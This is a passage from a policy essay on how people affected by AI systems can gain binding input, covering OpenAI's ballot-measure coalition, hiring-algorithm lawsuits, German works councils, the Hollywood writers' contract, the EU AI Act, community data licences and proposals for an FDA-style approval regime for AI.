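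In mid-March, child-safety and civil-society organisations asked OpenAI in a letter to withdraw the paused measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules on harms they had caused. The signatories noted that at least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The measure never reached the voters, and SB 1119, the law that replaced it, lets an injured child sue.

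### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's questions about the coalition. In June it published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that advocacy groups should be "honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing. The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, political candidates or campaigns. The statement did not mention the coalition or indicate that OpenAI had sponsored a ballot measure committee five months earlier, though the company may not have counted such a committee as a political campaign.

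By late August, OpenAI was taking some credit for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1119 referred to its "leadership on" the act (OpenAI, 2026). Ann O'Leary, the vice-president who signed the letter, had also signed the state filing.

In the June statement, OpenAI also tried to distance itself from Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund. The company said that he had done so in a personal capacity and that it did not direct the group. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reported in October that the group was spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI, while OpenAI's executives called for federal safety rules. Brockman is free to spend his own money, but legislators may reasonably wonder which position the company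 prefers.

Common Sense Media's partnership with OpenAI affected what the group was willing to accept in the ballot measure and kept its allies out of the negotiations, but it did not stop the group from criticizing OpenAI's product. In October, Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August, and found that most of its safeguards failed. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when the teenagers discussed suicide. A captured group would be unlikely to publish such findings.

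Smaller groups may find it harder to stay independent. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, has assets of about $130 billion and could become one of the largest funders of work on AI's effects. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, and that non-profits critical of OpenAI's restructuring have received subpoenas in related litigation. A charity deciding whether to criticise ChatGPT could therefore consider how doing so might affect its chances of receiving a grant or a subpoena.

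### Who is missing from patient groups

A group that takes no company money can still speak for only some of the people it claims to represent. Volunteering and learning enough science to be useful on a committee both take free time. Few organisations publish figures on their members' income or race, so the best evidence on who is missing is indirect.

One useful comparison is between two inherited diseases. Sickle cell disease, a blood disorder, affects roughly 100,000 Americans, most of them Black. Cystic fibrosis, which damages the lungs and digestion, affects about a third as many, most of them white. Both shorten lives. Farooq and colleagues (2020) compared research funding for the two between 2008 and 2018:

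| Average yearly funding per patient | Cystic fibrosis | Sickle cell disease |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $2,807 | $812 |
| Private foundations | $7,690 | $102 |

The gap in private money is about 75 to 1. Part of it exists because the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid a company to develop drugs and in 2014 sold its share of the royalties for $3.3 billion. But the foundation needed decades of donations before it could make that investment, and poorer families had less to give. The difference in federal funding suggests that advocacy also affects public money. The sociologist Rachel Kahan Best studied 19 years of data on 53 diseases and found that lobbying by a disease's advocates brought it more federal research funding.

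Severe illness keeps other people out of advocacy. At least a quarter of people with chronic fatigue syndrome are confined to their home or bed at some point, so the patients who attend meetings about it are probably among the healthier ones. Cancers that kill within months leave few survivors to run a charity. Relatives can speak for these patients, and often do so well, but they may care more about survival than a patient who is tired of treatment does.

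### People who do not know that a system judged them

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o knew exactly what they had lost and where to find each other, but rejected job applicants know much less. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He suspected that no person had read the application, and sued. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

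In May 2025 a judge allowed Mobley to pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Even if a tiny fraction of those decisions were unfair, the people affected could outnumber the members of most patient organisations, though hardly any of them had a reason to think of themselves as a group.

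Notices do not always reach the people affected. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and tell applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may have used no such tool. But the law lets employers judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, so applicants who see no notice cannot tell whether software scored them.

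People screened for jobs, tenancies or benefits are also unlikely to attract a corporate sponsor. A drug company can earn money from patients who demand its drug, and OpenAI could gain from parents who supported rules it could accept, but no software company profits from applicants who want to be scored less often. Trade unions, legal charities and journalists can advocate for these applicants, but they have to find them first, and usually only the employer or agency has the list. The American transplant network avoided this problem by making hospitals search their own records for the patients whom the old kidney formula had delayed.

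## What makes input binding: contracts, laws and approval before release

Few people affected by AI have a stronger legal power over it than employees in Germany, who can often stop their employer from introducing software that scores them until the two sides agree on how to use it. They do this through a works council, which staff elect and can set up in almost any workplace with at least five permanent employees.

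### German works councils

Under section 87 of Germany's *Works Constitution Act*, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical devices designed to monitor how employees behave or perform. The Federal Labour Court interprets this broadly. According to the law firm Freshfields, the requirement covers any device objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever its purpose. Most workplace AI keeps some record of who did what, so the CHRO Association's guide for employers, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), treats section 87 as the core provision on AI.

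Suppose a warehouse wants software that ranks its staff by how fast they pick orders. The Act leads the two sides through these steps:

1. The employer tells the council about the plan early enough for the council's objections to affect it.
2. The council calls in an expert at the employer's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the Act takes the need for granted when the council has to assess AI.
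3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement. It might let managers see the speed of a whole shift but not of each person.
4. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members. An independent chair stays out of the first vote. If that vote is tied, the committee discusses the matter again and the chair joins the second vote.
5. The committee's decision binds both sides. Either can ask a labour court to overturn it for exceeding the committee's powers, but only within two weeks.

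The employer therefore cannot simply install the software over the council's objection. But the council cannot block it forever, because the committee may approve it with conditions. The council still has much more power than the FDA's patient representatives, who can have one vote among a dozen scientists, while the workers' side appoints half of the committee's ordinary members. The expert also matters, because worker representatives disagree about how much of the technology they need to understand, and some manage with checklists and pilot projects.

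The council must also approve an employer's guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals, even if the employer used AI to draft them. This gives some protection to job applicants like Derek Mobley, who sued Workday. However, applicants cannot vote for the council, and its members may care more about their colleagues than about applicants.

The works council's power is much weaker when the employer cannot use a system to monitor anyone. Rödl's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024) describes a January 2024 case in which a works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT, and lost. The staff used private accounts at their own expense, so the company could not see what they typed. The law firm Littler expects courts to treat company accounts differently. The court added that the council still had a right to information and consultation,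 but Employment Law Worldview notes that this right does not let the council block the employer's decision.

Some of the workers whom software manages most closely cannot elect their own works council. According to Buse's *BAG on platform work*, the Federal Labour Court held in January 2026 that a group of employees who work in scattered places and take their instructions from an app cannot have its own council if it has no local management. A company that replaces local managers with an app could therefore also remove the basis for a local council.

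### The Hollywood writers' contract

American screenwriters won limits on AI by contract instead of by law, and it took a 148-day strike in 2023, as Coyle (2023), in *In Hollywood writers' battle against AI, humans win (for now)*, reported. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America, sets out the main terms:

- A studio cannot count text from an AI system as a writer's work. If it hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay to improve, it must treat the writer as the first author and cannot pay only the fee for a rewrite.
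- A studio cannot make a writer use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
- A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

The studios can still use AI. The contract also left open whether they may train AI on writers' scripts, and the Guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

Members approved the next contract in April 2026 with 90 percent in favour, according to WGA (2026), and it runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms, and WGA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2026) adds that a studio must notify the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts for payment to an outside company to train a commercial AI system that the public can use to create new material. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers.

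This is a modest gain, because the Guild cannot refuse the licence and the contract does not guarantee writers any of the money. The duty applies when a studio "grants" a licence, so the Guild may hear of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The duty also does not cover AI systems that belong to the studio or its affiliates. Writers have only consultative input on pay for training, while the older terms on credit and rewriting fees are binding and the Guild can take a breach to arbitration.

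The writers had the same kind of leverage as the AIDS activists, because the studios needed their work and the writers could withhold it. Welfare applicants lack this leverage, because if they refuse to take part, they only lose the benefit.

### What the EU AI Act gives affected people

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers people who have no union and no tie to the organisation that uses a system on them. It places extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about welfare benefits. However, it mostly gives affected people information or a chance to comment.

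Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise it, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to a national authority.

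The deployer does not have to consult the groups it lists. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have required most deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and give them six weeks to reply. In the final Act this became a suggestion in the introductory text, which is not binding. A city planning a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore have to record that the system could harm benefit recipients, but would not have to speak to any of them. For workers, the Act adds only a duty on the employer to inform the works council before using a high-risk system (Covington, *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects*, 2026).

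The Act also creates an advisory forum, whose members the European Commission chooses from industry, start-ups, universities and civil society. The forum meets at least twice a year and can write opinions when the Commission or the board of national authorities asks for them, but neither has to follow its advice. The Act reserves no seats for people whom AI systems have assessed.

Technical standards may matter more than the forum. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves European standards bodies to define this in practice. If a developer follows an officially recognised standard, regulators presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. For most high-risk uses, the developer checks its own compliance without an outside inspector. So a committee's choice of how to measure bias could decide whether a system like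 Smart Check passes.

Consumer and worker organisations can get EU funding to help write these standards, but the national standards bodies hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the main AI committee's members came from companies and consultancies, and about a tenth from civil society. Choosing between two measures of bias, as Amsterdam had to, is partly a decision about who should bear the mistakes. Companies know the most about how their systems work, but engineers have no special authority on that decision.

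Once a system is in use, anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a remedy. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in it. For a rejected applicant, this may be the most useful right in the Act, because the explanation could be the first evidence that other people were rejected for the same reason.

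Most of these rights do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The rules for other high-risk systems are postponed until August 2028. The delay covers deployers as well as developers, so no deployer has to write an impact assessment yet (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments only postponed them. People who think the requirements are too weak can also agree that the amendments only postponed them, since the duties remain largely intact but protect nobody until they apply.

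### The Participation Ledger

None of these rules would let affected people see whether their comments changed anything. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, a public-sector record that tracks each contribution from the person who made it to its effect on the system.

Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents what a new square could look like, and people at a workshop notice that the pictures leave out wheelchair-accessible paths. The city records the complaint, along with what the participants consented to and what it paid them. When the developers fix the problem, they log the change and link it to the complaint. They also write a test, with several prompts and a scoring guide, and run it on every later version. If a new version fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses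 the image generator until the developers fix it. The participants earn credits when their test catches a fault, and the city can convert these into pay.

Repeating the tests is the best part of the plan. If people who had recovered from eating disorders had written a few questions for Tessa, and someone had asked Tessa the same questions again after Cass added generative AI, the charity might have found the dieting advice before Sharon Maxwell did.

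No one has yet used the ledger on a working system. Mushkani checked that the format could hold sample entries, then compared its requirements with the published documents of four urban projects. All four described their participants' roles only in part. Only one reported its terms of payment, and none fully recorded how particular contributions had changed the system. These gaps show a need for better records, but they don't show that the ledger would meet it.

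A voucher also works only where the deployer has agreed, through a contract or its own release rules, to obey it. The deployer could decide who may issue one. The ledger records what developers say they changed and why, so an outsider must still run the tests to check those claims. Mushkani warns that organisations might fill in the fields for show, that people might submit poor tests to earn credits, and that officials might use the record to punish critics.

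Pandey and Saxena's objection to better record-keeping also applies here. The ledger links contributions to changes, which suits a request for wheelchair-accessible paths. But if a resident wants the city to abandon the system, the ledger will have no change to link to that request unless somebody has the authority to stop the system.

### Data licences written by disability organisations

Groups that hold data can set conditions before a developer gets it. For *Terms of Care* (2026), Choksi, Huda and colleagues helped three organisations for people with dwarfism or visual impairments write licences for their own photographs. Each had assembled 400 pictures showing its members as they wanted AI image generators to portray them.

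The organisations' project leaders attended a 90-minute class on copyright and data licences. Each then spent an hour going through a worksheet with a researcher. They chose between two standard Creative Commons licences, one that lets anyone do anything with the pictures and one that requires users to give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms. All three chose the stricter licence. They then added their own lists of permitted and forbidden uses and a statement of values.

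The added terms reflected each group's past experience. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments had seen pictures of disabled people turned into jokes online, so it prohibited changes to its photographs. An organisation for people with dwarfism prohibited any use in pharmaceuticals, including medical research, because it had long opposed the marketing of treatments to make its members taller or "less disabled". It also prohibited use in entertainment such as wrestling and circus acts. A survey of the general public would be unlikely to produce these rules.

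The leader of the Kenyan project asked whether such terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them. The worry is reasonable, because a licence has force only if a developer needs permission to use the pictures, and courts in some countries may decide that training an AI system does not require it. The standard licence the groups chose also allows users to modify the pictures and make money from them, so a clause that forbids either contradicts the rest of the document. A company that broke the terms could use that contradiction in its defence. To enforce the terms, the organisation would first have to discover the misuse, then pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country.

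Choksi and colleagues did not study what happened after the groups wrote their licences, so there is no evidence yet on whether developers comply with them. A British data access committee has firmer control because it can withhold data until it approves a project. This kind of control is difficult for the disability groups because they wanted their pictures to reach as many developers as possible.

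### The right to AI

Mushkani and colleagues propose a "right to AI" that would give communities a say even when they have no data or labour to withhold. People could help decide a system's aims, the data it uses and the risks it may take, which goes further than a right to contest a decision or have it explained. They describe four tiers of control, in which people are consumers, give feedback to companies, rely on government rules, or govern the system themselves. Cities would start with advisory local AI councils, which could later gain the power to decide. Public audits would check the systems, and community trusts would manage training data.

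Input from affected people has had some success on a small scale. In WeBuildAI, one of nine projects that Mushkani and colleagues reviewed, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it allocated more to poor areas with little access to food than the human staff had. This is good evidence that people without technical training can write sensible rules. But they had this influence because the project invited them, and they had no right to it otherwise.

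Critics of local control argue that citizens' bodies may lack expertise or entrench local prejudice. Mushkani and colleagues answer that specialists would still set technical limits in fields such as aviation and healthcare, and that national rules could work alongside local ones. More seriously, the proposal does not settle who would owe people this right or what a court could order if someone violated it. It also ranks government control below citizen control, although some of the firmest powers in medicine, such as the EU's leaflet test, depend on a regulator that must enforce them.

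### Public purchasing

Governments buy a great deal of software, so they can impose some conditions without a new law. Strange and Davis make this case in *Participation is The Medicine For AI Healthcare*, on behalf of a working group at HealthAI, an international organisation that works on regulating AI in health. They want the World Health Organization to include this approach in its digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033.

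Under their plan, a health ministry would require bidders to disclose whose data they trained a tool on and how communities had influenced its design. It would judge bids on prevention, health inequality and public trust as well as cost. The contract would require independent validation and incident reports, and let the ministry end it if the tool failed. Governments would also help patient associations monitor the tool's effects.

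This could be faster than legislation, and a supplier that wants to be paid has a reason to comply. The working group includes staff from Merck and Siemens Healthineers, so at least some people in large companies think such terms are workable. The plan is still a set of recommendations, and Strange and Davis do not report a trial of it. They recognise that a global company makes its main design choices long before a ministry sees the product. A small country may have to accept the tool as it is or go without it.

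Patients would depend on the ministry to enforce the contract, because they would not be parties to it. But they could object during purchasing, while an objection could still matter, unlike in Detroit, where the hearings on facial recognition came after the contract. A government could also require its ministries to consult patients before signing a contract, much as Oakland requires its officials to consult a commission before buying surveillance technology.

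### Proposals for an FDA for AI

A purchasing contract lets one buyer refuse a product, while a medicines regulator can refuse it for a whole country, so patients' advice to the regulator can matter even when it isn't binding. The parents who testified for eteplirsen had no vote, but the agency they addressed could approve the drug or keep it off the market. People harmed by chatbots have had no such agency to persuade.

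The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article of that name. The idea became better known in 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable AI models. That December the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale*, which applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large general systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute wanted developers to pass a series of approval gates by proving that their models were safe enough. Regulators would have direct access to the evidence, independent experts would check it, fees from industry would pay for the work, and monitoring would continue after release.

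The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more cautious in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It brought together specialists in medicines and AI and did not recommend simply copying the FDA. But it saw the power to withhold approval as the FDA's main strength, because that power makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect. It also stressed that the FDA checks whether a product works. People debating AI often go straight to its dangers and assume that it does what the seller claims.

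If Amsterdam had needed approval before using Smart Check, the city would have had to show that the system achieved its stated purpose of reducing needless investigations without treating any group unfairly. Smart Check failed to do either in its pilot, so a regulator could have refused it for not working, without deciding whether scoring benefit recipients is ever acceptable. The Participation Council, which thought it never was, might still have wanted its own veto.

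Approval alone does not give affected people a say. China requires companies to pass a security assessment for many generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public, and the tests cover political content that the government wants to suppress. An approval system serves affected people only if its rules let them influence what the regulator tests and how it weighs the results.

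### Where medicine and AI differ

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, concludes that the FDA's approach would fit the most advanced AI models badly if regulators applied it without changes. One reason is that the product is hard to define. A company seeks approval for a medicine to treat a particular condition, so the FDA knows what benefit to look for. ChatGPT has no such purpose, since the same model helps one person with homework and talks to another about suicide.

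Regulators could deal with part of this by approving uses instead of models. A hospital's sepsis alarm and a welfare office's fraud score each have a definite purpose, even if both run on a general model. People could still use a model for unapproved purposes, as they do with medicines. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs were for uses the FDA had not approved. But a doctor has to prescribe those drugs, while a lonely teenager can use a homework tool as a therapist without asking anyone. A rule against advertising a chatbot for therapy without evidence would help a little, but the teenager could still use the homework tool that way.

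AI products also change much more often than drugs. A pill contains the same substance years after its approval, while a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices through a law passed in December 2022, which lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. For example, the maker of software that detects eye disease might say that it will retrain the software on pictures from new cameras, and specify how it will test the result and what score counts as a pass. It can then make those changes without applying again, but needs a new review for anything outside the plan. This works for software with one task and a clear measure of accuracy. Such a plan would be harder to write for a chatbot, because its developer may not know what the next model will be able to do.

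AI systems can also harm people who never use them, whereas drug trials mainly measure effects on the people who take the drug. Robert Williams never used the facial recognition system that led Detroit police to arrest him, and a trial that asked only whether detectives found the software useful would have missed this harm. Medicine has some experience with this problem, since valproate injured children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The remedy is to choose endpoints that count harm to the people a system is used on, such as wrongful arrests or needless investigations per thousand people. Testing is more difficult than for drugs, because a passer-by cannot decline to be filmed the way a patient can decline to join a trial. A deployer can reduce the risk by first running a system on past cases without acting on the results, as Amsterdam did.

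People rejected by an algorithm also lack a shared diagnosis to bring them together, as patients have. If a regulator held an open hearing on a hiring tool, the software company would attend but most of the rejected applicants would not. The regulator would have to find them, for instance by requiring employers to contact a random sample of past applicants. Another option is a standing organisation such as a works council, which exists before the employer buys the software, so people do not have to be harmed first and then find each other. Most places have no similar body for tenants or benefit applicants, and Amsterdam abolished the one it had.

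Finally, it is often hard to show that an AI system caused a harm. Many people who develop delusions while talking to a chatbot may have been ill already. Trials before release would not always help, because serious harms can be rare. Suppose a chatbot causes a delusion in one of every 10,000 users. A trial of 3,000 people would have about a 74 percent chance of including no cases, but the same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 cases.

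The evidence is weak partly because no one has required developers to produce better. Developers can run randomised trials more easily than drug companies can, and they routinely compare versions of a product on large numbers of users to see which one people prefer. A regulator could require them to compare an existing safeguard with a stronger one in the same way and publish the results. It would be wrong to weaken safeguards for some suicidal users to test the effect, so part of the evidence would still have to come from monitoring after release, as it did for the link between the contraceptive pill and blood clots.

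### Whether approval would slow useful products

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that requiring approval can do more harm than good. After a 1962 law required drug makers to prove that new medicines worked, the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half. Peltzman thought patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. But his count is hard to interpret, because earlier drugs had not had to pass that test. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962, it found roughly three in ten ineffective, so some of the missing drugs probably would not have worked either.

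Delay could do more harm with AI, because models become outdated so quickly. A developer might replace its model in the months the FDA takes to decide on an application. OpenAI could also handle fees and paperwork more easily than a start-up or a university, so requiring approval could protect the largest companies from competition. This might help explain why the head of one of them asked for licences.

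These are good reasons not to require approval for every chatbot or spelling checker, but they are weaker for systems that people cannot avoid, such as welfare scoring and police facial recognition, where a mistake can deprive someone of income or freedom. Even for those systems, delay can hurt people. If the Allegheny screening tool did narrow the racial gap in investigations, delaying it for two years would have left more Black families facing unequal treatment from call screeners.

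Approval can also protect people less than it appears to. Most AI medical devices reach the American market after the maker shows that the device is similar to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Essure went through the FDA's strictest review for devices and still injured women. Its approval then made it harder for them to sue, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in 2008 that approval under this review blocks many claims under state law. Bayer used this defence, and judges dismissed some of the women's claims before the company settled. Families suing OpenAI could lose similar claims if Congress created an approval system for chatbots without expressly protecting the right to sue.

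A regulator could limit the delay by approving a promising system for a few offices before the evidence is complete. The remaining evidence could then arrive years late, as happened with eteplirsen. The regulator could make the deployer bear the consequences of lateness by having the approval expire on a fixed date unless the deployer has published its results by then.
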